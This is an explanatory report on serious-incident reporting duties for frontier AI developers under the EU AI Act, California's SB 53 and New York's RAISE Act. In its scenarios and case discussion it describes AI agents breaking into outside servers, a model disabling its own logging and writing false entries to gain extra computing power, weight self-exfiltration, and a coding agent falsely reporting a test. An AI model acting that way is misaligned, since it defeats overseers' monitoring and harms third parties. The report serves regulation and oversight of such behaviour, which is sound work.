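# Reporting serious AI incidents under EU, California and New York deadlines

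## The three laws and the developers they bind

Three laws require the developers of the most capable AI models to tell a government when something goes seriously wrong with one of them. The European Union's AI Act has imposed this duty since August 2025. California's duty took effect on 1 January 2026 under SB 53, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027 under the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. EU law calls an event that developers must report a "serious incident", and the two states call it a "critical safety incident". Since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer much the same models in Europe, California and New York, a single incident can start all three deadlines.

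Governments want these reports because the company that built the model holds most of the evidence about an AI incident. Its engineers have the logs, and they use a new model before anyone outside does. In the findings that open SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature found that authorities need prompt warning of emerging risks so that they can respond if a model develops capabilities that threaten the public. It also wanted a way to monitor what AI does after release. New York's legislature adopted the point about prompt warning almost word for word. The two aims conflict slightly, because a warning is most useful in the first hours, when few facts are known, while a useful record needs those facts and can wait for them.

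### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers both AI products and general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Its most demanding rules for models apply to those with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough that harm from them could spread across the EU market. Paragraph 1(c) of the Act's *Article 55* requires providers of these models to track and document serious incidents, and to report the relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They must report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

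A model generally falls into this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in a July 2026 comparison of the laws that the AI Office may exempt a model above this threshold or include one below it. The developer's revenue doesn't matter. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that the location of the company's headquarters doesn't matter either, because offering a general-purpose model in the EU is enough for the law to apply.

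The Act is less clear than the two state laws about how far the reporting duty covers unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but METR treats a company as bound once it trains a model that exceeds the threshold and that it will deploy in the EU. In the two states, a report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

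Providers had to comply with the duty from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that start date. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the powers escalate, starting with requests for information. An incomplete or misleading answer can bring a fine by itself.

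Developers may face a further sanction. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the July 2026 amendments to the Act, lists daily penalty payments for model providers of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for as long as a breach continues. But the new provisions, Articles 75a to 75d, follow an article about AI systems rather than models, and it is uncertain whether a late incident report could trigger the payments.

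The AI Office started using its powers quickly, sending model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By mid-October, incidents at AI laboratories had become the first test of enforcement (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In late November, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The staff for this work is small. A Commission official told Soares (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026) that the office has 145 people, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget.

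### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The phrase "without undue delay" sets no specific deadline, but the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. The Commission followed the Code with a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. The form's fields match the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

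Signing the Code affects how a provider proves compliance. The duty comes from Article 55 and binds signatories and non-signatories alike. Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European body adopts at the Commission's request. Only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the provider conforms, but the Code is still useful because a signatory that files on its schedule can cite it when the AI Office asks whether a delay was "undue". Missing the schedule makes the office's case much easier.

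Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the Code. METR also counts xAI as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter, and Soares, who calls the company X, reports that it signed only that chapter. Its signature still covers all the incident-reporting commitments, because they are all in that chapter.

Meta has not signed the Code. If one of its models has systemic risk, Article 55(1)(c) binds Meta anyway, and Meta must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The article does not list what would qualify. Meta would presumably need its own written procedure for detecting and documenting incidents, and a defensible reading of undue delay. It could argue, for example, that a security breach takes longer to understand than the five days the Code allows. The Commission would judge that argument with the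 Code's schedule in mind, so a much slower timetable would be hard to defend.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained or started to train a broadly capable "foundation" model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

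Section 22757.13(c) requires "a frontier developer", whatever its revenue, to report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. But only a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty for failing to report, according to the codified text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum was cut from $10 million in earlier drafts, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

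So a frontier developer with modest revenue that does not report an incident breaks SB 53 but owes no civil penalty under it. Its employees may still report the violation. SB 53 bars every frontier developer, whatever its size, from retaliating against employees responsible for incident risk who report a violation to the Attorney General with reasonable cause.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, but a model becomes a frontier model only if its developer "trained" it with more than that amount. Read literally, the reporting duty would not yet apply to an incident halfway through the run, because the model would not yet be a frontier model. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below the threshold, while New York's law does not include this encouragement.

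SB 53 has no clause limiting it to models that a company develops or offers in California. How far it applies outside the state therefore depends on general limits to what one state may regulate elsewhere. Those limits hardly matter for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have their headquarters in California.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Cal OES receives the reports, and the portal on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page accepts confidential submissions from developers and members of the public. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. New definitions could change which companies must report, but the recommendations go to the legislature and have no legal effect on their own.

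### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a first version of its law in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. In an accompanying memorandum, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The amending bill was introduced on 6 January 2026 and passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

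The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article that the December law had added and replaced it with one that takes much of its wording from SB 53. It also moved the start date from the ninetieth day after enactment to 1 January 2027. A summary of the RAISE Act from before 27 March 2026 may therefore describe thresholds and duties that no developer needs to prepare for.

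The RAISE Act's thresholds now match California's: 10²⁶ operations for a frontier developer, plus revenue above $500 million for a large one. Unlike SB 53, the act has an express territorial limit: it covers a frontier model only if at least part of the model's development, deployment or operation takes place in New York. A company that sells access to its model online can easily meet this condition, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as covering developers who make their models available in the state. Accredited colleges and universities in New York are exempt for academic research. The firm also says that a business that only builds on another company's model is not a frontier developer.

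New York's reporting duty, like California's, binds every frontier developer. The current text, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), gives the developer 72 hours to report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but again only from large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine mistakenly lists these fines among the provisions for all frontier developers, although section 1427 names only large ones.

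The DFS office has more power than Cal OES. It may adopt the rules it needs to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information that emerges after an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that names their contacts, and the office itself can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing. New York's duties could therefore grow without new legislation. They could also shrink or disappear if the federal government overrides state AI laws, as could California's.

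Suppose a startup trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earned $60 million last year, and sells access to the model in Paris, Los Angeles and Brooklyn. From January, it must report incidents under all three laws. If it fails to report, the EU can fine it up to €15 million, but the two states' penalty sections do not apply to it. If it had used only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would normally have to report only to the AI Office.

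### The other EU duty: Article 73

SB 53 is best compared with Article 55 of the EU AI Act, but comparisons often use Article 73 instead. Article 73 contains a second duty to report serious incidents, which applies to high-risk AI systems. These are finished products and tools in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, along with safety components of regulated products. Their providers will report to national authorities. If a recruitment tool runs on a general-purpose model, Article 73 applies to the company that provides the tool, while Article 55 applies to the company that provides the model, provided the model has systemic risk. The same company may provide both.

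Much of the confusion comes from the shared term "serious incident" and from the Commission's publishing schedule. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued detailed draft guidance on incident reporting, with an accompanying form, for high-risk AI systems. Model developers could mistake this guidance for their own, but its fourth paragraph excludes the separate obligation in Article 55(1)(c).

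The two duties now also apply from different dates. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* still gives August 2026 as the start of Article 73 reporting, but an amending regulation has since moved that date. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the general-purpose model obligations among those that continue to apply, so a model developer that assumed the delay covered its incident reports would already be out of compliance.

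The table shows the three duties as of December 2026. It leaves out the 24-hour notice that California and New York require when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Law | Status | Recipient | Headline deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
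| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Cal OES | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; in force from 1 January 2027 | DFS office | 72 hours |

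## Which events must be reported

A developer must report an event only if it meets the severity test in one of the three laws. The EU's test covers harm that has already happened, and a single death is enough. California and New York share a test that mostly requires either an injury with a particular cause or a disaster, meaning more than fifty casualties or over a billion dollars of damage. Their test also covers one kind of deception by a model, even if nobody is harmed. A developer may therefore have to report a death to the EU's AI Office but not to California, and falsified logs to California but not to the AI Office.

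### The EU's four outcomes

Article 3(49) of the AI Act sets two conditions for a serious incident. An AI system must have malfunctioned or had an "incident", and this must have caused at least one of four outcomes, whether directly or indirectly. The July 2026 amendments did not change this definition, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its marked-up text of the Act.

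Point (a) is "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health", so harm to one person is enough. The Act does not define serious harm to health, but the Code of Practice counts mental as well as physical harm, so a chatbot conversation that puts a user in psychiatric care could qualify. The link between the model and the harm may be indirect, so point (a) also covers harm that results when a person acts on what a model wrote.

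Point (b) is "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". The Act uses the definition of critical infrastructure in a 2022 directive, which covers assets and systems necessary for essential services such as electricity and drinking water. The disruption must be both serious and irreversible. If an AI agent blacks out a city for six hours and the operator then restores the power, the disruption is serious but not irreversible in the ordinary sense of the word. The blackout could still qualify under another point, for example if a patient died or a transformer burned out.

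Point (c) is "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Unlike the other three points, it sets no minimum severity. The EU's data protection and anti-discrimination laws both protect fundamental rights, so on a literal reading a model that reveals one customer's address to another could cause a serious incident. A developer would answer that the Act is defining a *serious* incident, so a trivial infringement cannot be one. Point (c) matters for break-ins by AI agents because an intrusion is much easier to bring within the definition if it exposes personal data. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that most of the reported attacks by rogue agents did not expose any.

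Point (d) is "serious harm to property or the environment". The Act gives no monetary threshold and does not specify whether property includes data, software or trade secrets. The two state laws set a threshold of a billion dollars and define property to include intangible property.

These outcomes matter only if there was an incident or a malfunction. The best guide to those terms is the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, which does not cover model providers but interprets the same definition. According to DLA Piper (2025), the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, particularly one with actual or potential negative consequences. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance that the provider documented. The Commission does not want a strict line between the two. Its examples, listed in Hunton's *European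 Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour.

Those examples suit a recruitment tool better than a model that can attempt almost any task. Suppose a user tricks a model into explaining how to make a poison, and someone dies. If the developer had trained the model to refuse, its safeguards failed, which is easy to call a malfunction. But the developer could argue that the model worked as built if it never tried to block such answers. The Code suggests reporting the first case, because it requires information about any "failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". In the second case, the death itself makes it hard to justify not reporting, but the wording leaves more room for argument.

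### Two gaps in the EU definition

Article 3(49) concerns AI systems, while Article 55(1)(c) imposes its duty on the providers of models. A system is the thing people use, such as a chatbot with its interface, tools and filters. The model is the component inside it that generates the output. In most cases the mismatch makes little difference, since a model can hardly hurt anyone except through some system, and even an agent in a test environment is arguably a system. It matters more when a model is just a file of weights on a server. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

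The European Commission has filled this gap by interpretation. Paragraph 103 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treats an incident or malfunction of a general-purpose *model* as a serious incident if it leads to any of the four outcomes.

The other gap concerns computer security. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with incidents, sets a reporting deadline for "a serious cybersecurity breach". This category includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself. But none of the four outcomes in Article 3(49) is a security breach, so an intrusion that exposes no personal data and does little damage has a deadline under the Code but is not clearly a serious incident under the Act. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails for any term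 that Article 3 defines. A signatory could therefore argue that the deadline applies only to breaches that also lead to one of the four outcomes.

The AI Office also rejects that argument in paragraph 103 of the guidelines. It considers that the duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and exfiltration, because such breaches may affect two other duties in Article 55, to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to keep the model secure. This is sensible policy but a contestable reading of the text. Article 55 already deals with security in a separate point, and a developer could argue that legislators would have added breaches to the definition if they had wanted every serious breach reported.

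The guidelines do not bind developers. According to paragraph 9, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer that ignores paragraph 103 may therefore have to defend that choice in court.

Commentators disagree about how strong the developer's case would be. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be. Even on the AI Office's reading, someone must decide which breaches are "serious", a word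 that neither the guidelines nor the Code's glossary defines for this purpose.

Many of these events happen during testing, when the Act's exclusion of models still in development may apply. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes from the Act's combined definitions of model, provider and placing on the market that the duties may not apply to a model its developer has not released. The Commission's guidelines take a broader view, in which a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and all the provider's later work, before and after release, counts as development of the same model. On that view, an accident while testing a new version of a model already on sale is covered. The commentary's argument is strongest for a model that the company never intends to release.

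### California's four categories

Section 22757.11(d) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, if anyone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
2. harm that follows from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. loss of control of a frontier model, if this leads to a death or a bodily injury;
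4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Under the weights category, theft is reportable only if somebody is hurt as a result. The injury need not be serious, which makes this category and the loss-of-control category stricter than the EU test in one respect. If a developer loses control of a model running a warehouse robot and the robot breaks a worker's finger, the developer must report the injury, while in the EU it could argue that a broken finger is not serious harm to health. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", which is probably the most important undefined term in either state's test.

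The definition of catastrophic risk matters for two of the four categories. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

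- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that, if a human did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes three sources of risk: information publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss, so a $40 billion drop in a developer's market value after news of an incident would add nothing towards the billion-dollar threshold.

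This definition leaves out some large disasters. If criminals directed a model step by step through an attack on a payment network and caused $2 billion in losses, the condition about human oversight would not be satisfied, because the criminals supervised the model. The model would not have evaded its user's control either. If the criminals had broken its safeguards, the state could argue that it evaded its *developer's* control, but a court might find that a strained description of a model following its user's instructions. The bill's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the legislature's concerns, yet the definition covers hacking mainly when the model acts on its own.

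The amount of harm required is also open to dispute. The text most naturally means that a catastrophic risk materialises when the mass casualties or the billion-dollar loss occur. The Attorney General could argue that it is enough for such a risk to exist, such an event to begin and harm to result, even if a quick response keeps the toll to five deaths. In practice, five deaths after an agent escaped its developer's control would be reportable anyway as a loss of control.

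The deception category is the only one that requires no harm. The model must deceive the frontier developer, the deception must subvert controls or monitoring, and it must occur in a way that demonstrates that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An agent that fools only a customer's monitoring system falls outside the text because it has not deceived the developer. The statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase in risk. The developer's most recent risk assessment of the model would be a reasonable choice, since behaviour that contradicts it shows that the risk is higher than the company believed.

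SB 53 has a second, broader definition of critical safety incident in its whistleblower provisions (section 1107 of the Labor Code), but that definition does not expand what a company must report to Cal OES. It covers all foundation models, not only frontier models, and includes unauthorised access to weights that results in damage to or loss of property. It helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect, namely those responsible for the risk of such incidents. An engineer who guards weights against theft may therefore have whistleblower protection even though the company has no duty to report a theft that injures nobody.

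### Where New York's wording differs

New York's definition is the same in substance as California's. Section 1420(4) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's four categories in the same order and the same words. The two laws' definitions of catastrophic risk differ only in minor wording, and both laws define property as "tangible or intangible property". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also concludes that the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois will apply essentially the same test from the start of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta.

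The same words could still come to mean different things in the two states. Section 5 of SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and New York's amending bill has no matching instruction. The DFS office might use its rulemaking power to explain what "loss of control" means. Cal OES has the narrower power to designate federal reporting rules that developers may follow instead. California's yearly review of definitions covers only the terms for models and developers, so it will not settle the meaning of "loss of control".

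Before the March 2026 amendment, New York had a different test. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* described reportable incidents under the original bill as including breaches by outside attackers and alarming behaviour by models. The law that starts in January does not require developers to report stolen weights if nobody is hurt, but a guide based on the original bill may say that they must.

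### Five invented events

We assume that the developer has signed the Code of Practice, that its model exceeds every computing threshold and is on sale in all three places, and that New York's law is in force.

- *Stolen weights.* An intruder copies the model's weights from the developer's servers. Nobody appears to have used them yet.
- *Break-in.* An agent working on a customer's programming task finds a password online, uses it to enter an unrelated company's servers and copies some source code. The clean-up costs $3 million.
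- *Fatal advice.* A man asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his heart medicine. It tells him that he can, and he dies two weeks later.
- *Deception in use.* An agent doing research inside the developer switches off the logging of its actions, writes false entries to hide the gap, and gives itself access to more computing power. Staff find out a fortnight later.
- *Deception in a test.* The agent does the same in a sealed environment that staff built to see whether it would.

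The table separates the text of Article 3(49) from the AI Office's reading of it because the outcome of two cases depends on which is used. California and New York share a column because their tests are the same.

| Event | EU: Article 3(49) alone | EU: as the AI Office reads the duty | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no injury | Probably not: none of the four outcomes clearly applies | Yes: exfiltration of weights is a cybersecurity breach | No: the weights category requires death or bodily injury |
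| Break-in at an outside company, no injury | Unclear: depends on harm to property and personal data | Yes, if the breach is serious | No: no injury, and damage far below $1 billion |
| One death linked to a chatbot's advice | Yes: death of a person | Yes: death of a person | Probably not: bad advice is not an obvious loss of control |
| Deception of monitors in ordinary use | No: none of the four outcomes | No, unless it is also a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
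| The same deception in a test built to provoke it | No: none of the four outcomes | No: the test contained it | No: the evaluation exception applies |

If a model's weights are stolen, lawyers would disagree most about whether the theft is serious harm to property under point (d). Losing sole possession of the weights might count, since they can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. But the developer still has its copy, and it would be odd to call a theft from its servers an incident or malfunction of an AI system. A developer that accepts the AI Office's reading doesn't need to resolve this question.

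In California and New York, even a theft of model weights worth over a billion dollars would not be a catastrophic risk that materialised, because theft by a human is not one of the three listed things a model might do. That could change if the model had copied itself out, since it would then have evaded its developer's control. It would also change if someone later used the stolen weights and injured a person.

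**Break-in.** Three million dollars may or may not count as serious harm to property under the EU Act. If the copied files contained personal data, point (c) would be a surer basis for reporting. The Code fits this case better than the guidelines do, because its deadline applies when the involvement of the developer's model led to a breach, which covers an agent attacking someone else. The guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". That phrase could cover only attacks on the developer, but the guidelines also explicitly mention cyberattacks, which makes that reading doubtful.

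The result under state law is clearer because, although an unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of catastrophic conduct, the damage is about one three-hundredth of the threshold. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in also fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A developer should still check whether the agent hid the intrusion from its monitors. If it did, the deception category might apply, and the intrusion would be evidence of the increased risk.

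**Fatal advice.** The EU duty is the strictest in this case. The death is clear and an indirect link is enough, so any dispute would be about whether the advice contributed to it. The man might have already decided to stop, or his heart might have failed anyway. Under the Code, a signatory must report if it suspects the causal link "with reasonable likelihood", even if it hasn't settled that question.

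The state test depends on the meaning of "loss of control". The phrase seems more likely to be read narrowly, as a model acting beyond its developer's power to direct or stop it. A family's lawyer could argue that a model is also out of control to the extent that it breaks its developer's rules on medical advice, but that reading would make almost every harmful error a critical safety incident, in a law whose other categories concern stolen weights, catastrophes and deception. The catastrophic-risk category is also unlikely to apply. Even if the same advice killed sixty people, their deaths would be hard to describe as a single incident, and a human who gave such careless advice would probably not have committed murder or assault.

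**Deception in use.** The agent deceived its developer and disabled its monitoring, so the only condition in the state test still open to argument is whether the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Taking more computing power after hiding from the monitors is strong evidence that it does, because a model that does both is harder to detect and stop. A coding agent that falsely reports having run a test has also deceived someone, but that lie alone is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties. Many real cases will fall between these two.

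A company might also argue that software cannot deceive unless it intends to. The state laws do not address this. The Code's glossary avoids the question of intent by defining deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and a court might borrow that approach. In the EU, the same facts are reportable only if the agent's unauthorised access to computing power amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach.

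**Deception in a test.** The states' exception covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deception. If staff were testing the model's hacking skills and it unexpectedly falsified its logs, the exception would probably not apply, because they had not designed the evaluation to elicit deception. The developer would then have to consider the remaining conditions. This distinction matters in practice because the Hugging Face break-in began during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The exception applies only to the deception category, so if a model escapes from a test and its actions injure someone, the loss-of-control category applies whatever staff designed the test to do.

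### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The AI Act does not use the term. Under Measure 9.2 of the Code, signatories are to track, document and report patterns that they find when monitoring a model after release and can reasonably connect to a serious incident. One example is data on near misses, either individual or aggregated.

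A near miss does not by itself require a report. The developer gives the AI Office this information as background to a serious incident that did happen, and not in the initial report. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about heart medicine forty times, and a pharmacist corrects the mistake each time. The developer does not have to report any of these cases. If the forty-first user dies after following such advice, the earlier cases belong in the fuller reports that follow the initial one, because they show that the death was part of a pattern. The developer can include them only if it kept records of them before the death.

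Whether an event is a near miss also depends on the earlier dispute about the definition. If security breaches count as serious incidents only when they cause one of the four outcomes, a harmless break-in is a near miss. On the AI Office's reading, a serious break-in is a serious incident even if it causes none of those outcomes. A company's incident log should therefore record the facts separately from the label, so that staff can reclassify an event without reconstructing it.

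Researchers often use "incident" more broadly than these laws do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that caused harm and near misses as incidents, and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. A company that uses this broader definition internally will count many incidents that are not serious incidents under EU law.

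California and New York do not mention near misses, but their deception category in effect requires developers to report one type. Large frontier developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Through these summaries, the state may learn of a dangerous discovery inside the company even if it never qualifies as a critical safety incident.

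### Harm done or danger shown

The main argument for requiring harm is that harm is easier to prove than danger. A death leaves a record outside the company, which a regulator can compare with the reports it has received. The developer must still work out what caused the death, but it need not judge how dangerous its own product has become. This matters when the law fines companies for missed reports, because a company should be able to tell in advance what it must do. A test of danger also burdens the companies that look hardest for problems. If two developers have equally deceptive models and only one monitors its agents closely, that one will have more to report. The states' exception for evaluations reduces this problem, but it does not protect a company that monitors ordinary use.

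The argument against waiting for harm is that the report may arrive too late to be useful. California's legislature wanted prompt warning of capabilities that may threaten the public, yet three of its four incident categories apply only after someone has been hurt or property destroyed. Harm also depends partly on luck. An agent that breaks into a server with a stolen password may find holiday photographs or a hospital's patient records, but the model's failure is the same in both cases. GovAI points out that limited, voluntary investigations of some recent incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, produced concrete lessons for building safer systems. If the law required reports only after harm, learning such lessons from other incidents would depend on the company's willingness to share information.

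GovAI therefore recommends making it mandatory to report near misses and including incidents that occur during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes trials of safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. These would respond to the main weakness of a danger test, which is that the developer holds the evidence, interprets it, and has reasons to conclude that it means little. The "materially increased catastrophic risk" test is especially vulnerable to this problem, since two honest engineers could read the same logs and disagree about whether it was met.

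Some warning signs take much less judgement to identify, such as whether model weights left the developer's systems or an agent entered a computer without permission. The AI Office reads the EU duty as covering serious breaches whether or not anyone is hurt, which is close to this kind of test. It can produce an early warning, and investigators can check the facts afterwards. However, this reading rests on a paragraph of non-binding guidance. The EU could give it a firmer legal basis by adding security breaches to Article 3(49). California and New York could remove the injury requirement from their category for model weights, so that the theft of a frontier model would be reportable while the authorities still had time to look for the thief.

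## When each deadline starts and how long it runs

New York's deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days, but New York's can still end later if it starts late enough. Each deadline starts at a trigger, which is what the company must know before the time begins to run. The EU and both states worded their triggers loosely enough to allow an early reading and a late one, and the gap between the two can be longer than the deadline itself.

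### What the company must know

Under Measure 9.3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, published by the European Commission, each initial deadline starts when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". The deadline doesn't start until a company knows both that something happened and that its model had a part in it. Suppose a water utility's pumps fail on Monday and the evening news covers the failure. If a developer learns on Thursday that its model was running inside the control software, its deadline starts on Thursday, even if its staff saw the news on Monday.

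Measure 9.3 applies if the model led to the harm or if the signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did, so a signatory cannot wait for proof. It is less clear whether the deadline can start running when the signatory knows the model was involved but does not yet suspect that it led to the harm. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that a man who died had been using its chatbot, and on 9 March finds the conversation in which the chatbot told him to stop his heart medicine. The Code allows ten days for a death, so the report is due on 11 March if the days run from 1 March, and on 19 March if they run from 9 March.

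The wording of Measure 9.3 supports the earlier date, because it refers to "involvement" as well as causation, and "involvement" is the weaker term. The argument for the later date is that many of the people who die in any week will have used a chatbot, and there is no serious incident to report until something connects the model to the death. The later date is more workable, provided the developer started looking for the conversation as soon as it heard of the death.

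California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. The section does not define discovery. The 15 days could start when a company finds the event, however it later classifies it, or only once the company also discovers what makes the event reportable, such as an injury or a materially increased catastrophic risk.

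Several features of SB 53 support the early reading. A developer may amend its initial report when it discovers more, so the legislature evidently expected reports based on incomplete facts. Fifteen days is also long enough to investigate, which suggests that the investigation should happen within that period, not before it. Courts must also construe the act liberally. An analysis of the bill on the California Legislature's website described the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". The deadline cannot literally run from the incident, since a developer that discovered one after three weeks would already be late, but the wording suggests that the analyst did not expect a long gap between the incident and the start of the 15 days.

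The late reading rests on the definition of a critical safety incident as an event with specified consequences, because nobody can discover those consequences before they happen. An engineer who finds falsified logs has found deception, but may need days of testing to see whether it demonstrates a materially increased risk. New York's law is weak support for this reading. Its legislature borrowed most of SB 53 and then added a separate trigger for reasonable belief, which a developer could argue would have been unnecessary if discovery already included it. But a bill New York passed in 2026 is poor evidence of what California's legislators meant in 2025.

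The best answer probably lies between the two. Because a company discovers facts before its lawyers classify them, the 15 days should start once the company knows facts that satisfy each part of the definition, even if nobody has yet compared them with the statute.

New York's legislature avoided some of this uncertainty by writing two triggers. The New York State Senate's text requires a report within 72 hours of either a "determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred or learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Under the second trigger, the time runs once the company knows such facts, even if nobody there believes an incident has occurred. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, reads the standard as requiring action before anyone has confirmed the harm.

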